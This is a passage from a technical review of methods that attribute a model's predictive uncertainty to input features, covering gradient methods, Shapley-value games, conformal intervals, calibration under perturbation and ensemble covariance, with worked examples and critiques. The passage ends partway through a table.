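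### UA-Backprop

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) presents UA-Backprop, a method that doesn't require choosing a baseline. It passes an ensemble's uncertainty back through the class probabilities and the logits (the raw class scores from which a network computes those probabilities) to the pixels, keeping the total uncertainty the same at each stage.

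It begins by dividing the uncertainty among the classes. Entropy is already a sum with one term per class, so the epistemic contribution of class i is

−p̄ᵢ log p̄ᵢ − (1/M) Σ (−pₘᵢ log pₘᵢ)

where pₘᵢ is the probability that member m gives to class i. If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each class contributes about 0.27 of the 0.53 bits.

For each member, UA-Backprop then divides each class's amount among the logits. It takes the slope of the class probability with respect to each logit and applies a softmax function to turn the slopes into positive shares that add up to 1. A temperature setting controls how uneven the shares are. For a class with probability 0.9 in a two-class problem, the class's own logit receives 55 per cent of the amount at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.1.

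Finally, Wang and colleagues use an existing gradient method, mainly FullGrad, to map the pixels that affect each logit. FullGrad combines each pixel's slope and value with contributions from the network's internal constants. They take absolute values and apply another softmax so that each map adds up to 1. They then multiply each map by its logit's amount, add the results and average over the ensemble to get the final attribution.

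The pixel scores add up to the uncertainty and are never negative. Wang and colleagues wanted both properties because they interpret the scores as marking imperfections in the image. But a pixel that makes the image easier to classify can't receive a negative score, and the final softmax assigns some of the uncertainty even to pixels that the network ignores. The correct total is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate, since any map of positive numbers can be rescaled to add up to the uncertainty.

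To test the method, Wang and colleagues blurred the pixels with the highest scores and measured how much the epistemic uncertainty fell. They used four image datasets and blurred at most 2 or 5 per cent of the pixels. On average, UA-Backprop removed 61 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with 58 per cent for Blur IG (a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image), 56 per cent for ordinary integrated gradients and 39 per cent for CLUE.

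The individual results are more mixed than the average. UA-Backprop came first in only one of the eight comparisons, while Blur IG came first in five. Integrated gradients did better than UA-Backprop on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and FullGrad did better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, although Wang and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms both. UA-Backprop's main advantage was that it never did very badly, whereas Blur IG removed only 31 per cent on MNIST at the lower limit. Blur IG may also have benefited from a test that uses blurring.

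An appendix to *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* describes a test in which the source of the added uncertainty is known. The researchers replaced one patch of each test image with the same patch from a random training image, so it no longer matched its surroundings. They kept the 200 images whose uncertainty rose most and checked whether the 10-by-10 box with the highest average score overlapped the patch. UA-Backprop located the patches better than the other methods. This is stronger evidence than the blurring test, although it covers only images in which the patch had clearly raised the uncertainty.

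Wang and colleagues also used the maps to train classifiers on small sets of 500 to 4,000 images, by giving more weight to some regions than others. Average accuracy rose from 48.8 to 51.4 per cent. Maps from integrated gradients raised it to 50.7 per cent, so the simpler method gave about 70 per cent of the gain.

### Paths from a generated image

Perez and colleagues keep integrated gradients but generate a separate baseline for each image. They use a variational autoencoder, a generative model with an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and a decoder that turns codes back into images. The method has four steps:

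1. Search for a code z whose decoded image is similar to the original, plausible under the generative model, and almost certain to belong to the class that the classifier already predicts. This image is the baseline.
2. Search for another code that reproduces the original image as closely as possible.
3. Move in a straight line between the two codes and decode each point on the way. This gives a series of realistic images that change gradually from the baseline to the reproduction. A short straight path through pixel space then corrects any remaining difference from the original.
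4. Add up the changes in entropy along the path and assign them to the pixels that produced them.

The first search minimises

d(ψ(z), x) + (1/2m) Σ zⱼ² − λ log f_c(ψ(z))

where ψ is the decoder, d measures the difference between two images, m is the length of the code, f_c is the probability of the predicted class and λ is a large number. Because the baseline has almost no entropy, the scores add up to nearly all the entropy of the original.

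The blurring test of Perez and colleagues helps separate the effects of the baseline and the path. The table gives the percentage of entropy removed by blurring the highest-scoring pixels. Blurring was limited to 5 per cent of the image's information content, approximated by compressed file size, for digits and clothing, and to 10 per cent for the three questions about faces.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smiles | Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes |
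|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path, plain baseline | 50.8 | 19.6 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| Straight path, generated baseline | 87.2 | 43.1 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 17.9 |
| Generated path and baseline | 86.6 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| CLUE, pixel differences | 28.9 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

For small greyscale images of digits and clothing, the generated baseline accounts for the whole improvement, and a straight path does slightly better than a generated one. The generated path helps with faces, most clearly with smiles. Averaging the results from a black and a white baseline also raised the figure for smiles from 8.5 to 18.5 per cent, without a generative model.

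These percentages are the best Perez and colleagues could obtain, because they tuned the strength of the blur for each task and heavier blurring worsened every method. The percentages are also hard to compare with results from other tests. CLUE removed 29 per cent of the uncertainty on digits in their test but 87 per cent in the test by Wang and colleagues, who used different networks, a different uncertainty measure and a limit based on the number of pixels.

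The first search looks for a more certain image of the class the classifier already predicts. If the classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9, the attribution identifies what keeps the image from being a clear 9, but the user would probably rather know what makes it look like a 4.

Unusual inputs cause a different problem. In the running example, a generative model fitted to the training points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) would probably produce only inputs with equal features. Its closest reproduction of (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), where the variance is zero. The baseline and the reproduction are then the same point, so the realistic part of the path has no length. All the variance appears on the short final correction from the reproduction to (2, 1), which attributes 1/3 to each feature. Perez and colleagues found no significant difference in entropy between their reproductions and the originals, but they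 tested images similar to those in the training data.

### Explaining a variance output

Another approach is to train a model with a separate output for its uncertainty and then explain that output with an ordinary attribution method. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, call this variance feature attribution. Their network outputs a mean and a variance, and its loss is the logarithm of the variance plus the squared error divided by the variance. Up to a constant factor, this is the loss Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used for each ensemble member. Training with it from the start can be unstable, so Iversen and colleagues first train on squared error alone and then switch to the full loss. Adapting an existing regression network only requires adding one set of weights to its last layer and training it further.

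Three explainers were tried on the variance output: integrated gradients, SHAP, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). SHAP estimates a feature's effect by averaging over many combinations of the other features. LRP distributes the output backwards through the network according to how much each neuron contributed.

To test their method on known noise sources, Iversen and colleagues generated 41,500 examples with 75 features. Seventy features determined the mean, and the other five determined the noise through a formula with squares and products. They compared their method with CLUE and with Watson and colleagues' InfoSHAP, in which a second model learns to predict the first model's squared errors. The table shows what fraction of the five noise features each method placed in its top five. The first two columns use scores averaged over 200 inputs, and the last uses each input's own scores.

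| Method | 200 most uncertain inputs | 200 random inputs | Single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output with SHAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Variance output with integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Variance output with LRP | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| InfoSHAP | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| CLUE | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Choosing five features at random would find 0.07 of them on average, so CLUE was no better than chance except on the most uncertain inputs. CLUE scores each feature by how much it changes to reach a more certain input, and an input that is already fairly certain needs little change. When scores were averaged over many inputs, all three explainers of the variance output found almost every noise source. For a single input, integrated gradients found fewer than two of the five. The test may account for some of this drop, because it treats all five features as correct for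 every input, even though a feature can have almost no effect on the noise at some values.

Iversen and colleagues also added five noise features to real data on red wine, aircraft control and law students. On these datasets, SHAP on the variance output found between 85 and 93 per cent of the noise features for single inputs. In every comparison, it came first or tied with InfoSHAP.

The explainers ranked differently on images. Iversen and colleagues made images with a white digit that set the label's mean and a grey digit that set its standard deviation. LRP attributed 94 per cent of the uncertainty score to the grey digit and 3 per cent to the white one. Integrated gradients attributed only 38 per cent to the grey digit and 62 per cent to the white one. Iversen and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients tends to focus on individual pixels instead of patterns. If the baseline was black,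 brightness may also have contributed, because integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, and white is further from black than grey is.

The method needs enough data to learn the variance. Iversen and colleagues added noise to the three features with the highest scores, which should have made the variance output worse at predicting squared errors. For the aircraft data, with 13,750 examples, the rank correlation fell by 0.17 when they used SHAP to pick the features. For red wine, with 1,599 examples, the correlation changed by no more than 0.004, whichever method they used. The red wine scores seem to explain an output that had learned little about the noise, though they may look just as precise.

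A learned variance describes only aleatoric uncertainty, so explaining it does not reveal when an input is unfamiliar. For an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, the network still outputs some variance, and SHAP divides it among the features without indicating that the network is extrapolating. In the running example, the method has nothing to attribute. With an ensemble whose members each output a mean and a variance, one could separately attribute the average variance and the disagreement between the means.

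The explanation of the variance may also resemble the explanation of the prediction. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network that corrects gyroscope readings, and the y-axis gyroscope received the highest score for both the correction and its uncertainty. The uncertainty scores were computed for the logarithm of the variance, so they add up to the logarithm of the ratio between the variance at the input and the variance at the baseline. A feature with a score of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, therefore accounts for a doubling of the variance.

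### Reconstruction error as estimate and explanation

The per-feature estimate in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* comes from a decoder, which learns to reconstruct the input from the features that the predictor's own encoder has extracted. If x̂ is the reconstruction, the Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate, or RUE, is

RUE(x) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

and each feature's error is its score. The underlying assumption is that the decoder reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, and that the predictor makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

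A second version, egRUE, gives more weight to features that matter for the prediction:

egRUE(x) = Σⱼ ωⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

The weights ωⱼ come from expected gradients, which multiplies the slope of the prediction by the difference between the input and a training example, then averages this product over many training examples. The weights are the absolute values of these averages, rescaled to add up to 1.

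The researchers tested egRUE on two tables of cancer-screening data, a set of retinal scans and a set of blood-cell images. On the lung cancer data, it separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.814 for ordinary entropy, but this difference was well within the variation between runs. On the colorectal cancer data, both scored 0.812, and entropy correlated better with the size of the error. The paper emphasises large gains over deep ensembles, but the ensemble was a weak baseline on the colorectal data, where its uncertainty had a correlation of −0.26 with the error.

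The advantage was clearer on images. The estimate distinguished the retinal scans from scans in another collection with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.742 for the next best method. But the researchers also added images from other collections to the test sets for detecting wrong predictions, and these made up half of the blood-cell test set. That favours an estimate that recognises unfamiliar images well.

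The evidence for the explanations is weaker. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring colorectal features and retrained the model, it performed better and more steadily if egRUE, rather than RUE, had chosen the features to remove. In one lung-cancer case, the model wrongly predicted cancer, and egRUE assigned 0.48 of a total uncertainty of 0.916 to the answer "smoker". An oncologist remarked that the model should know how much the patient smokes. The suggestion is medically sensible, but the score shows only that the decoder recovered the answer poorly and that the answer mattered to the prediction, not that a count of cigarettes would make the model more certain.

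Five medical experts then judged blood-cell predictions, first with only an uncertainty score and again with an explanation added. With the score alone, they agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations generally moved their confidence in the right direction, except when the model was wrong but had low uncertainty. In four of the 15 responses to such predictions, the experts became more confident in the wrong answer because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image.

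In the running example, reconstruction error gives a different explanation for each of the three equally good models. Suppose each model's prediction is also its encoding. A decoder trained on (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) learns to divide the encoding by 4 and return the result for both features. With model 2, it reconstructs (2, 1) as (1.5, 1.5), so each feature gets a score of 0.5. With model 1, the reconstruction is (1.25, 1.25), and the scores are 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. Model 3 gives the reverse. RUE is 1 in all three cases. egRUE attributes all the uncertainty to x₂ with every model, because x₁ = 2 equals the training average and so has a weight of zero.

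At (10, 10) the decoder reconstructs the input perfectly, so RUE is zero and wrongly indicates certainty, as the ensemble's variance does. The paper's proof that RUE bounds the prediction error from above and below assumes a well-trained network with linear activations and invertible layers. The upper bound would also mean that a perfectly reconstructed input always has a perfect prediction, which can't be true when outcomes are noisy.

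The weights in egRUE also make it miss features that affect the uncertainty but not the prediction. The researchers prove that a feature with no effect on the prediction gets a score of zero, and they treat this as an advantage. But in the two-feature example from Watson and colleagues, Z is the only feature that controls the uncertainty, and the best prediction does not depend on it, so egRUE would assign Z none of the uncertainty.

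### Choosing a method in practice

Gradient methods need access to a differentiable model, which rules out random forests and other tree-based models. Sensitivity analysis suits quick checks over a whole dataset, such as finding features that an operator should keep within their usual range. Integrated gradients is better for explaining a single case if the user can name a baseline. Perez and colleagues divided the path into 25 or 50 steps, so an ensemble of five would need 125 to 250 gradient calculations per image.

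UA-Backprop suits an existing ensemble of image classifiers when no good baseline is available. Wang and colleagues describe it as needing a single backward pass, but its formula uses a separate pixel map for every class and every ensemble member, so computation should grow with the number of classes. Perez and colleagues' generated paths require a trained generative model and two searches per image. That effort is easiest to justify for complex images from a narrow domain, such as faces, where the generator works well.

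For regression with plenty of data and noise that varies between cases, a variance output is the most practical of these options, and its explanations have the best support from tests with known noise sources. In those tests, SHAP did best on tables and LRP did best on images. But Schiller and colleagues found that gradient-based methods gave more consistent uncertainty attributions than methods that alter the input, such as SHAP. Consistent attributions don't necessarily match the true noise source, so someone choosing an explainer should try at least two on data with a planted source of noise.

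RUE and egRUE can flag unfamiliar inputs with little computation. In the paper's measurements, egRUE took 2 milliseconds per case, compared with 10 for a deep ensemble. They are a poor choice when the main concern is noisy outcomes, and a variance output would be better for users who want to know which measurement to repeat.

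## Dividing uncertainty among features with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. To explain uncertainty, researchers treat the features as the members and the uncertainty as the amount to divide. Unlike gradient methods, this method also works with tree-based models.

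### Averaging over every order

The calculation starts with no features and adds them one at a time, recording how much the uncertainty changes as each one joins. It repeats this for every possible order, and a feature's Shapley value is its average change. If v(S) is the uncertainty when only the features in the set S are present, and there are d features in all, the Shapley value of feature j is

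φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S with j added) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

The shares add up to the uncertainty with all features minus the uncertainty with none. Shapley values are the only rule with this property and three others: features that always make the same contribution get equal shares, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and if v is the sum of two quantities, each feature's share of v is the sum of its shares of those quantities. Because of the last property, a feature's share of the total entropy can equal its aleatoric share plus its epistemic share.

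A model needs a value for every feature, so v also needs a rule for the missing ones. In the running example, suppose that zero replaces a missing feature:

| Features present | Input to the models | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (2, 0) | 8/3 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 2/3 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 2/3 |

If we add x₁ first, the variance rises by 8/3, and adding x₂ then lowers it by 2. If we add x₂ first, the variance rises by 2/3, and adding x₁ then changes nothing. The average changes are 4/3 for x₁ and −2/3 for x₂, which add up to the variance of 2/3. Integrated gradients gave the same scores from the baseline (0, 0). The two methods always give the same scores when the uncertainty is a quadratic function of the features, but they can differ for other functions.

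A negative share means that adding the feature lowers the uncertainty on average. Here, x₂ = 1 brings the two features closer together than x₂ = 0 would, so the models disagree less. The share averages a rise in uncertainty when the features are added in one order and a larger fall when they are added in the other. x₂ is still important, since replacing it with zero would quadruple the variance.

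### Four games for a predictive distribution

Game theorists call v the value function, and each choice of v defines a different game. Watson and colleagues studied several games whose value functions use the whole predictive distribution instead of a single number such as its variance. In the table, p_S is the distribution of the outcome given only the features in S, p_all is the distribution given all of them, and p₀ is the distribution given none. H is entropy. D(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero when they are equal. The cross-entropy C(p, q) is H(p) + D(p, q).

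| Game | Value of a set S | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| KL | −D(p_all, p_S) | D(p_all, p₀) |
| Cross-entropy | −C(p_all, p_S) | D(p_all, p₀) |
| Information gain | −H(p_S) | H(p₀) − H(p_all) |
| Entropy | H(p_S) | H(p_all) − H(p₀) |

Earlier researchers had proposed the KL and cross-entropy games. These differ only by H(p_all), which is the same for every S, so they give identical shares. The entropy game is the information-gain game with the signs reversed.

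Suppose 30 per cent of all loan applicants default, but the model gives one applicant a 70 per cent chance of default. The KL game divides about 0.49 bits among the features, because it measures how far they moved the prediction. In the entropy game, the features' shares add up to zero, because that game measures the change in uncertainty, and a 70 per cent chance is exactly as uncertain as a 30 per cent chance.

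The shares in the entropy game can also add up to a positive number. Watson and colleagues give an example in which a feature X equals 1 in 80 per cent of cases. The outcome has a probability of 0.75 if X = 1 and 0.5 if X = 0. Without knowing X, the probability is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.88 bits. Learning that X = 0 raises the entropy to 1 bit, so X gets a share of 0.12 bits.

### The link to conditional independence

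Two variables are conditionally independent given some information if, once that information is known, neither helps predict the other. Watson and colleagues prove that in all four games, adding a feature to S contributes nothing, whatever the input, if and only if the outcome is conditionally independent of that feature given S. Ordinary Shapley values for a prediction lack this guarantee because they can be zero for a feature that changes only the outcome's spread, like Z in the example with X and Z.

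The guarantee is weaker for a single input. A feature that adds no information contributes zero, but an informative feature can also contribute zero. In one of the paper's examples, learning X moves the probability of the outcome from 0.4 to 0.6. The entropy is the same at both values, so X contributes zero in the entropy game even though it changes the prediction. The KL game can also give zero when positive and negative terms cancel, as they do at one of the inputs.

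Watson and colleagues prove that exact cancellations are extremely rare among all possible distributions, but warn that near-cancellations may be common in finite data. Positive and negative effects can also cancel because a Shapley value averages a feature's contributions to many sets of other features. A small Shapley value is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

### What practical software computes

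An ordinary model can't compute H(p_S) because it only accepts complete inputs. SHAP software fills in the missing features many times, applies a function to each completed input and averages the results. If that function is the entropy of the model's prediction, the result is an average entropy, which is usually lower than H(p_S). Averaging the predicted probabilities before taking the entropy would include the uncertainty due to the missing features.

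The gap can be large. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 equally often and the outcome always equals it. Without the feature, the outcome is a coin toss with an entropy of 1 bit, so the entropy game gives the feature −1 bit. The averaged version fills in a 0 or a 1, gets a certain prediction each time and gives the feature zero. Both answers are reasonable, since the feature removes all the uncertainty about the outcome but doesn't make any case more uncertain than another.

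Watson and colleagues use the averaged version in all their experiments. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* does the same, on the grounds that estimating a separate distribution for every set of features is intractable. In this version, the shares add up to the entropy at the input minus the average entropy over the population. A positive share means that the feature makes this case more uncertain than average. The shares can add up to zero for a very uncertain case if most other cases are just as uncertain. The conditional-independence result does not apply to the averaged version. In the coin-toss example, the outcome depends entirely on the feature, but the feature's share is always zero.

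The same paper extends the averaged game to models that predict several outcomes together, such as the temperatures at noon and 1 p.m. If a feature changes only the correlation between the two temperatures, separate explanations for noon and 1 p.m. would give it zero. But if the temperatures are jointly normal, raising their correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowers their joint entropy by 1.2 bits. The paper therefore defines one game for the joint entropy and another for the uncertainty that each outcome adds to the ones before it. A feature's shares in this sequential game add up to its joint share, so a user can see at which step the feature matters.

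### Testing whether a feature's shares stay near zero

A practitioner deciding whether to keep a feature needs to know how large its Shapley values are across many cases. Watson and colleagues split the data in half, train the model on one half and compute the feature's Shapley values on the other. They then take the range that excludes the lowest and highest 5 per cent of these values. The feature's Shapley value for a new case from the same population has at least a 90 per cent probability of falling in that range.

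They tested this on the simulated data in which five features control the variance and five others control the mean. Over 50 repetitions, the ranges contained between 89.5 and 90.4 per cent of new values, close to the target. For the variance model, the narrowest range among the five relevant features was −0.227 to 0.302. The widest among the irrelevant ones was −0.052 to 0.129, so the test separated the two groups.

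But every one of these ranges includes zero, even for the relevant features, because the shares measure departures from an average and so tend to average out to about zero. The method sets no threshold for a "narrow" range, so the user has to judge the width. The guarantee also covers only the computed scores and would hold even if the variance model were wrong.

### Tests on shifted and missing data

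Watson and colleagues also tested their method on covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs after training. They trained boosted trees on four public datasets, including breast cancer and diabetes records, and added a little random noise to one feature of each test set. The altered features then received large positive or negative shares, although their values rarely left the range of the training data. This supports using the method to find which sensor or data field has changed. However, the evidence consists of plots for one altered feature per dataset, and real shifts often affect several features at once.

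A test on film reviews was only illustrative, because nobody knows the correct attribution for each word. In one review that the classifier could not confidently label as positive or negative, the method attributed the uncertainty to the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained", which agrees with how a person would read the review.

The last experiment concerned active feature acquisition, in which someone decides which missing values are worth paying to collect. Watson and colleagues used 5,000 simulated training examples, deleted up to half of the feature values at random and ranked the features by the size of their shares. With half the values missing, the AUROC for ranking features that affected the variance above irrelevant ones was 0.682, where chance is 0.5. The experiment did not simulate buying the values, so it doesn't show how much buying them would improve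 the predictions.

### Explaining conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction turns the output of almost any regression model into an interval with a stated chance of containing the outcome. In the split version, one part of the data trains the model and another part calibrates the interval. Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the 90th smallest prediction error is 5. The interval for a new case is then the prediction plus or minus 5, and it has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the outcome. The guarantee requires the new case to come from the same population as the calibration cases, and it holds on average over cases, not for each one.

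Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, use Shapley values to explain these intervals. They consider three ways to build them:

- The standard method uses the same margin for every input.
- The locally adaptive method multiplies the margin by a second model's estimate of the typical error for that input.
- Conformalised quantile regression predicts a low and a high value and then moves both endpoints by the same calibrated amount.

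The value of a feature set can be the width of the interval, its lower endpoint or its upper endpoint. A flood planner, for example, might care only about the upper endpoint, the highest likely river level. With the standard and locally adaptive methods, the upper endpoint is the prediction plus half the width, so a feature's Shapley value for the endpoint is its share of the prediction plus half its share of the width. A feature can therefore have a large share of the upper endpoint simply because it raises the prediction. Reporting the width shares as well would show whether it also widens the interval.

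Il Idrissi and colleagues train and calibrate a new model for every set of features instead of filling in missing ones. This avoids artificial inputs but changes what the attribution explains. Suppose the price of a house depends strongly on its floor area, but the pricing error is equally large for all houses. A model trained without floor area would need much wider intervals, so floor area gets a large share of the width. That share doesn't explain why one house has a wider interval than another, because the full model gives every house an interval of the same width.

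This may explain the result of their simulation, which used 10,000 training examples and 99 per cent intervals. As in Watson and colleagues' data, one group of features controlled the mean and another controlled the variance. The attributions of interval width fell between those of the mean and those of the variance. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that intervals contain information beyond the mean and variance, but retraining alone could produce the same pattern, because leaving out a feature that controls the mean makes the errors larger and the intervals wider.

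#### Equal and proportional shares

Il Idrissi and colleagues also compare Shapley values with proportional Shapley values, which divide the effects of combinations differently. In the running example, x₁ alone produces a variance of 8/3 and x₂ alone produces 2/3, for a total of 10/3. The variance with both is only 2/3, so the combination has an effect of −8/3. Shapley values divide this effect equally, which gives 4/3 and −2/3. Proportional Shapley values divide it in the ratio of the individual effects, here 4 to 1:

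x₁: 8/3 − (4/5)(8/3) = 8/15

x₂: 2/3 − (1/5)(8/3) = 2/15

These shares also add up to 2/3, but x₂'s share is no longer negative. Whether x₂ appears to reduce the disagreement therefore depends on the rule for dividing the combined effect, as well as on the choice of zero for missing features. Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest computing both kinds of share and looking more closely at cases where their rankings differ.

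They applied the methods to seven real datasets. On concrete strength data, the features ranked differently in importance for the width than for the prediction. On Facebook post data, the ranking for the upper endpoint changed with the division rule and the choice between a linear model and a random forest. None of these datasets has a known correct attribution, so the differences show how sensitive the rankings are but not which ranking to prefer.

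### Cost and sampling error

A dataset with d features has 2^d sets of features. Retraining for every set required 4,096 models for a dataset with 12 features and would require about a trillion for one with 40. Filling in values avoids retraining, but the number of sets still doubles with each added feature. Watson and colleagues note that exact Shapley values are intractable for many common kinds of model even when the features are independent.

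The usual solution is to sample some of the orders. In a simulation with 16 features, Il Idrissi and colleagues found that 1,000 sampled orders took about a tenth as long as the exact calculation. The estimates are correct on average, and their error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of orders. Datasets with many features still require a lot of computation. For a dataset with 238 features, 50 orders required 11,841 models.

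Shapley scores estimated from sampled orders can be wrong even when they add up to the correct total. In the running example, a single sampled order gives either 8/3 and −2 or 0 and 2/3. Both pairs add up to the variance of 2/3, but neither matches the true values of 4/3 and −2/3. With 100 random orders, the typical error in each score is still about 0.13. Random fill-in values add more error, and so does Monte Carlo dropout if the uncertainty estimate changes from run to run. Users should repeat the calculation because SHAP scores for ensemble disagreement can vary a good deal between runs.

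### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the choice of fill-in values can change the explanation completely. The training points in the running example were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the features were always equal. Three reasonable rules give three different answers for the input (2, 1):

| Replacement for a missing feature | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4/3 | −2/3 |
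| The value from a random training example | 0 | 2/3 |
| The value from a training example that matches the known feature | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With random training examples, x₂ gets the whole variance because 1 is the lowest value in the data, whereas x₁ = 2 is the average. The matching rule always fills in a missing feature with a value equal to the other feature's, so the models disagree only when both features are present, and the two get equal shares. This rule keeps the completed inputs realistic, but it can give a share to a feature the model ignores if that feature helps predict one the model uses.

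Watson and colleagues leave the choice of how to fill in values to practitioners. They compared several methods on simulated data with four correlated features, for which they could calculate the correct shares. Methods that modelled the correlations tended to do better when the correlations were strong, but no method was best throughout. Replacing features independently is defensible when the question is about the model's behavior, but the fill-in values should preserve the correlations when the question is what can be learned about a real case from its known features.

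### When removal makes the uncertainty estimate unreliable

Replacing features independently often creates inputs unlike any in the training data, where the uncertainty estimate may be wrong. The curved ensemble, which fits the same three training points, has a variance of 0.0006 at (2, 1) but 0.15 at (0, 0). When missing features are set to zero, the attribution starts from the artificial input (0, 0), and both features get negative shares because the variance is higher there than at the real input. The explanation then mostly describes how the models behave at (0, 0).

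Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured how well classifiers stay calibrated when parts of their input are altered. They replaced features of tabular data with their averages, and blurred parts of images or set them to zero. The models became poorly calibrated on many of these inputs. The researchers used a calibration error based on KL divergence, which is zero for perfect calibration. Each model's highest error was between 0.012 and 0.863 on tabular data and between 0.037 and 0.418 on images.

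Ordinary calibration doesn't reliably fix this. Temperature scaling, fitted on unaltered examples, increased the highest error in seven of eight tests on tabular data. A model can therefore pass a calibration check on real cases and still give misleading probabilities on the inputs that a Shapley method creates.

The remedy that Decker and colleagues propose, ReCalX, fits a separate temperature for each level of alteration:

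1. Divide the possible fractions of altered features into ranges, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent.
2. For each range, create altered copies of validation examples and fit the temperature that makes their predicted probabilities most accurate.
3. When computing an explanation, apply the temperature for the fraction of features that are missing.

They used 200 validation examples and made ten altered copies of each one for every range. ReCalX reduced the highest calibration error by 80 to 97 per cent on images and by 7 to 92 per cent on tabular data. The predicted class stays the same, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change their order.

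Better calibration also seemed to improve the explanations. On a dataset of electricity prices, removing the three features ranked highest with ReCalX and retraining the model raised its loss by 33 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the three ranked highest without it. An earlier paper from the same group, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared image explanations with the regions that people considered important. For one network, ReCalX raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.164 to 0.240. The retraining result is stronger evidence, since a network may not rely on the regions that people consider important.

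The theoretical support for individual explanations is weaker. Decker and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far miscalibration can move the scores for one input, but part of the bound doesn't depend on calibration. At 95 per cent confidence, that part alone is about 4.9, while the mean squared difference between two sets of Shapley values for a probability cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore provides no guarantee in practice, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

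Both papers explain predictions, and neither tests ReCalX for explaining uncertainty. This extension is natural for total entropy, which depends directly on the predicted probabilities. But changing the temperature also changes the entropy of the prediction for the original input, so the user should report the recalibrated entropy along with its explanation. ReCalX is less suited to epistemic uncertainty, because calibrating an ensemble's average probabilities doesn't ensure that its members' predictions differ by the right amount. Retraining for each set of features avoids the altered inputs, but it takes a lot of computation, and the resulting explanation is no longer of the original model alone.

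## Tracing disagreement within an ensemble to features and pairs of features

Gradient methods and Shapley values can explain almost any uncertainty estimate, because they need only its gradient or its values at different inputs. More information is available for explaining an ensemble's variance, because the variance is computed from several predictions that can each be explained separately. Bley and colleagues combine these separate explanations into an explanation of the variance. Their method appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Pattern Recognition* in 2025.

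### From products of predictions to pairs of features

If an ensemble has M models with predictions y₁ to y_M, its variance is a weighted sum of products of predictions:

s² = Σ bₘₙ yₘ yₙ

The sum runs over every ordered pair of models (m, n), including pairs with m = n. The weight bₘₙ is 1/M − 1/M² when m = n and −1/M² otherwise. In the running example, with predictions 5, 6 and 7, each squared prediction has weight 2/9. Each product of two different predictions has weight −1/9 and occurs twice, so the variance is (2/9)(110) − (2/9)(107) = 2/3.

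To explain the variance, it is therefore enough to explain the products. Multiplying models 1 and 3 gives

(x₁ + 3x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 10x₁x₂ + 3x₂²

Each outer term belongs to one feature, but the middle term belongs to both, and any way of splitting it between them would be a convention. Attributing the product to pairs of features is more natural. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues had done this in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) for models that rate how similar two inputs are, such as two scanned astronomical tables.

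Bley and colleagues apply the same idea to an ensemble. Let Rᵢₘ be the contribution of feature i to the prediction of model m, according to some ordinary explanation method. In the product of predictions m and n, the pair of features i and j then receives Rᵢₘ × Rⱼₙ. Adding up these amounts with the weights above gives

Cᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σ Rᵢₘ Rⱼₘ − R̄ᵢ R̄ⱼ

where the sum runs over the models and R̄ᵢ is the average contribution of feature i. This is the covariance of the two features' contributions across the ensemble. In practice, the user explains each model's prediction separately and then computes the covariance matrix of the results. An ensemble of ten models needs ten ordinary explanations.

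The result also follows from a basic rule of statistics. If each prediction is the sum of its features' contributions, the variance of the predictions equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of those contributions.

### A source of disagreement that also reduces it

For the linear models in the running example, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value. At (2, 1) the contributions are:

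| Model | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
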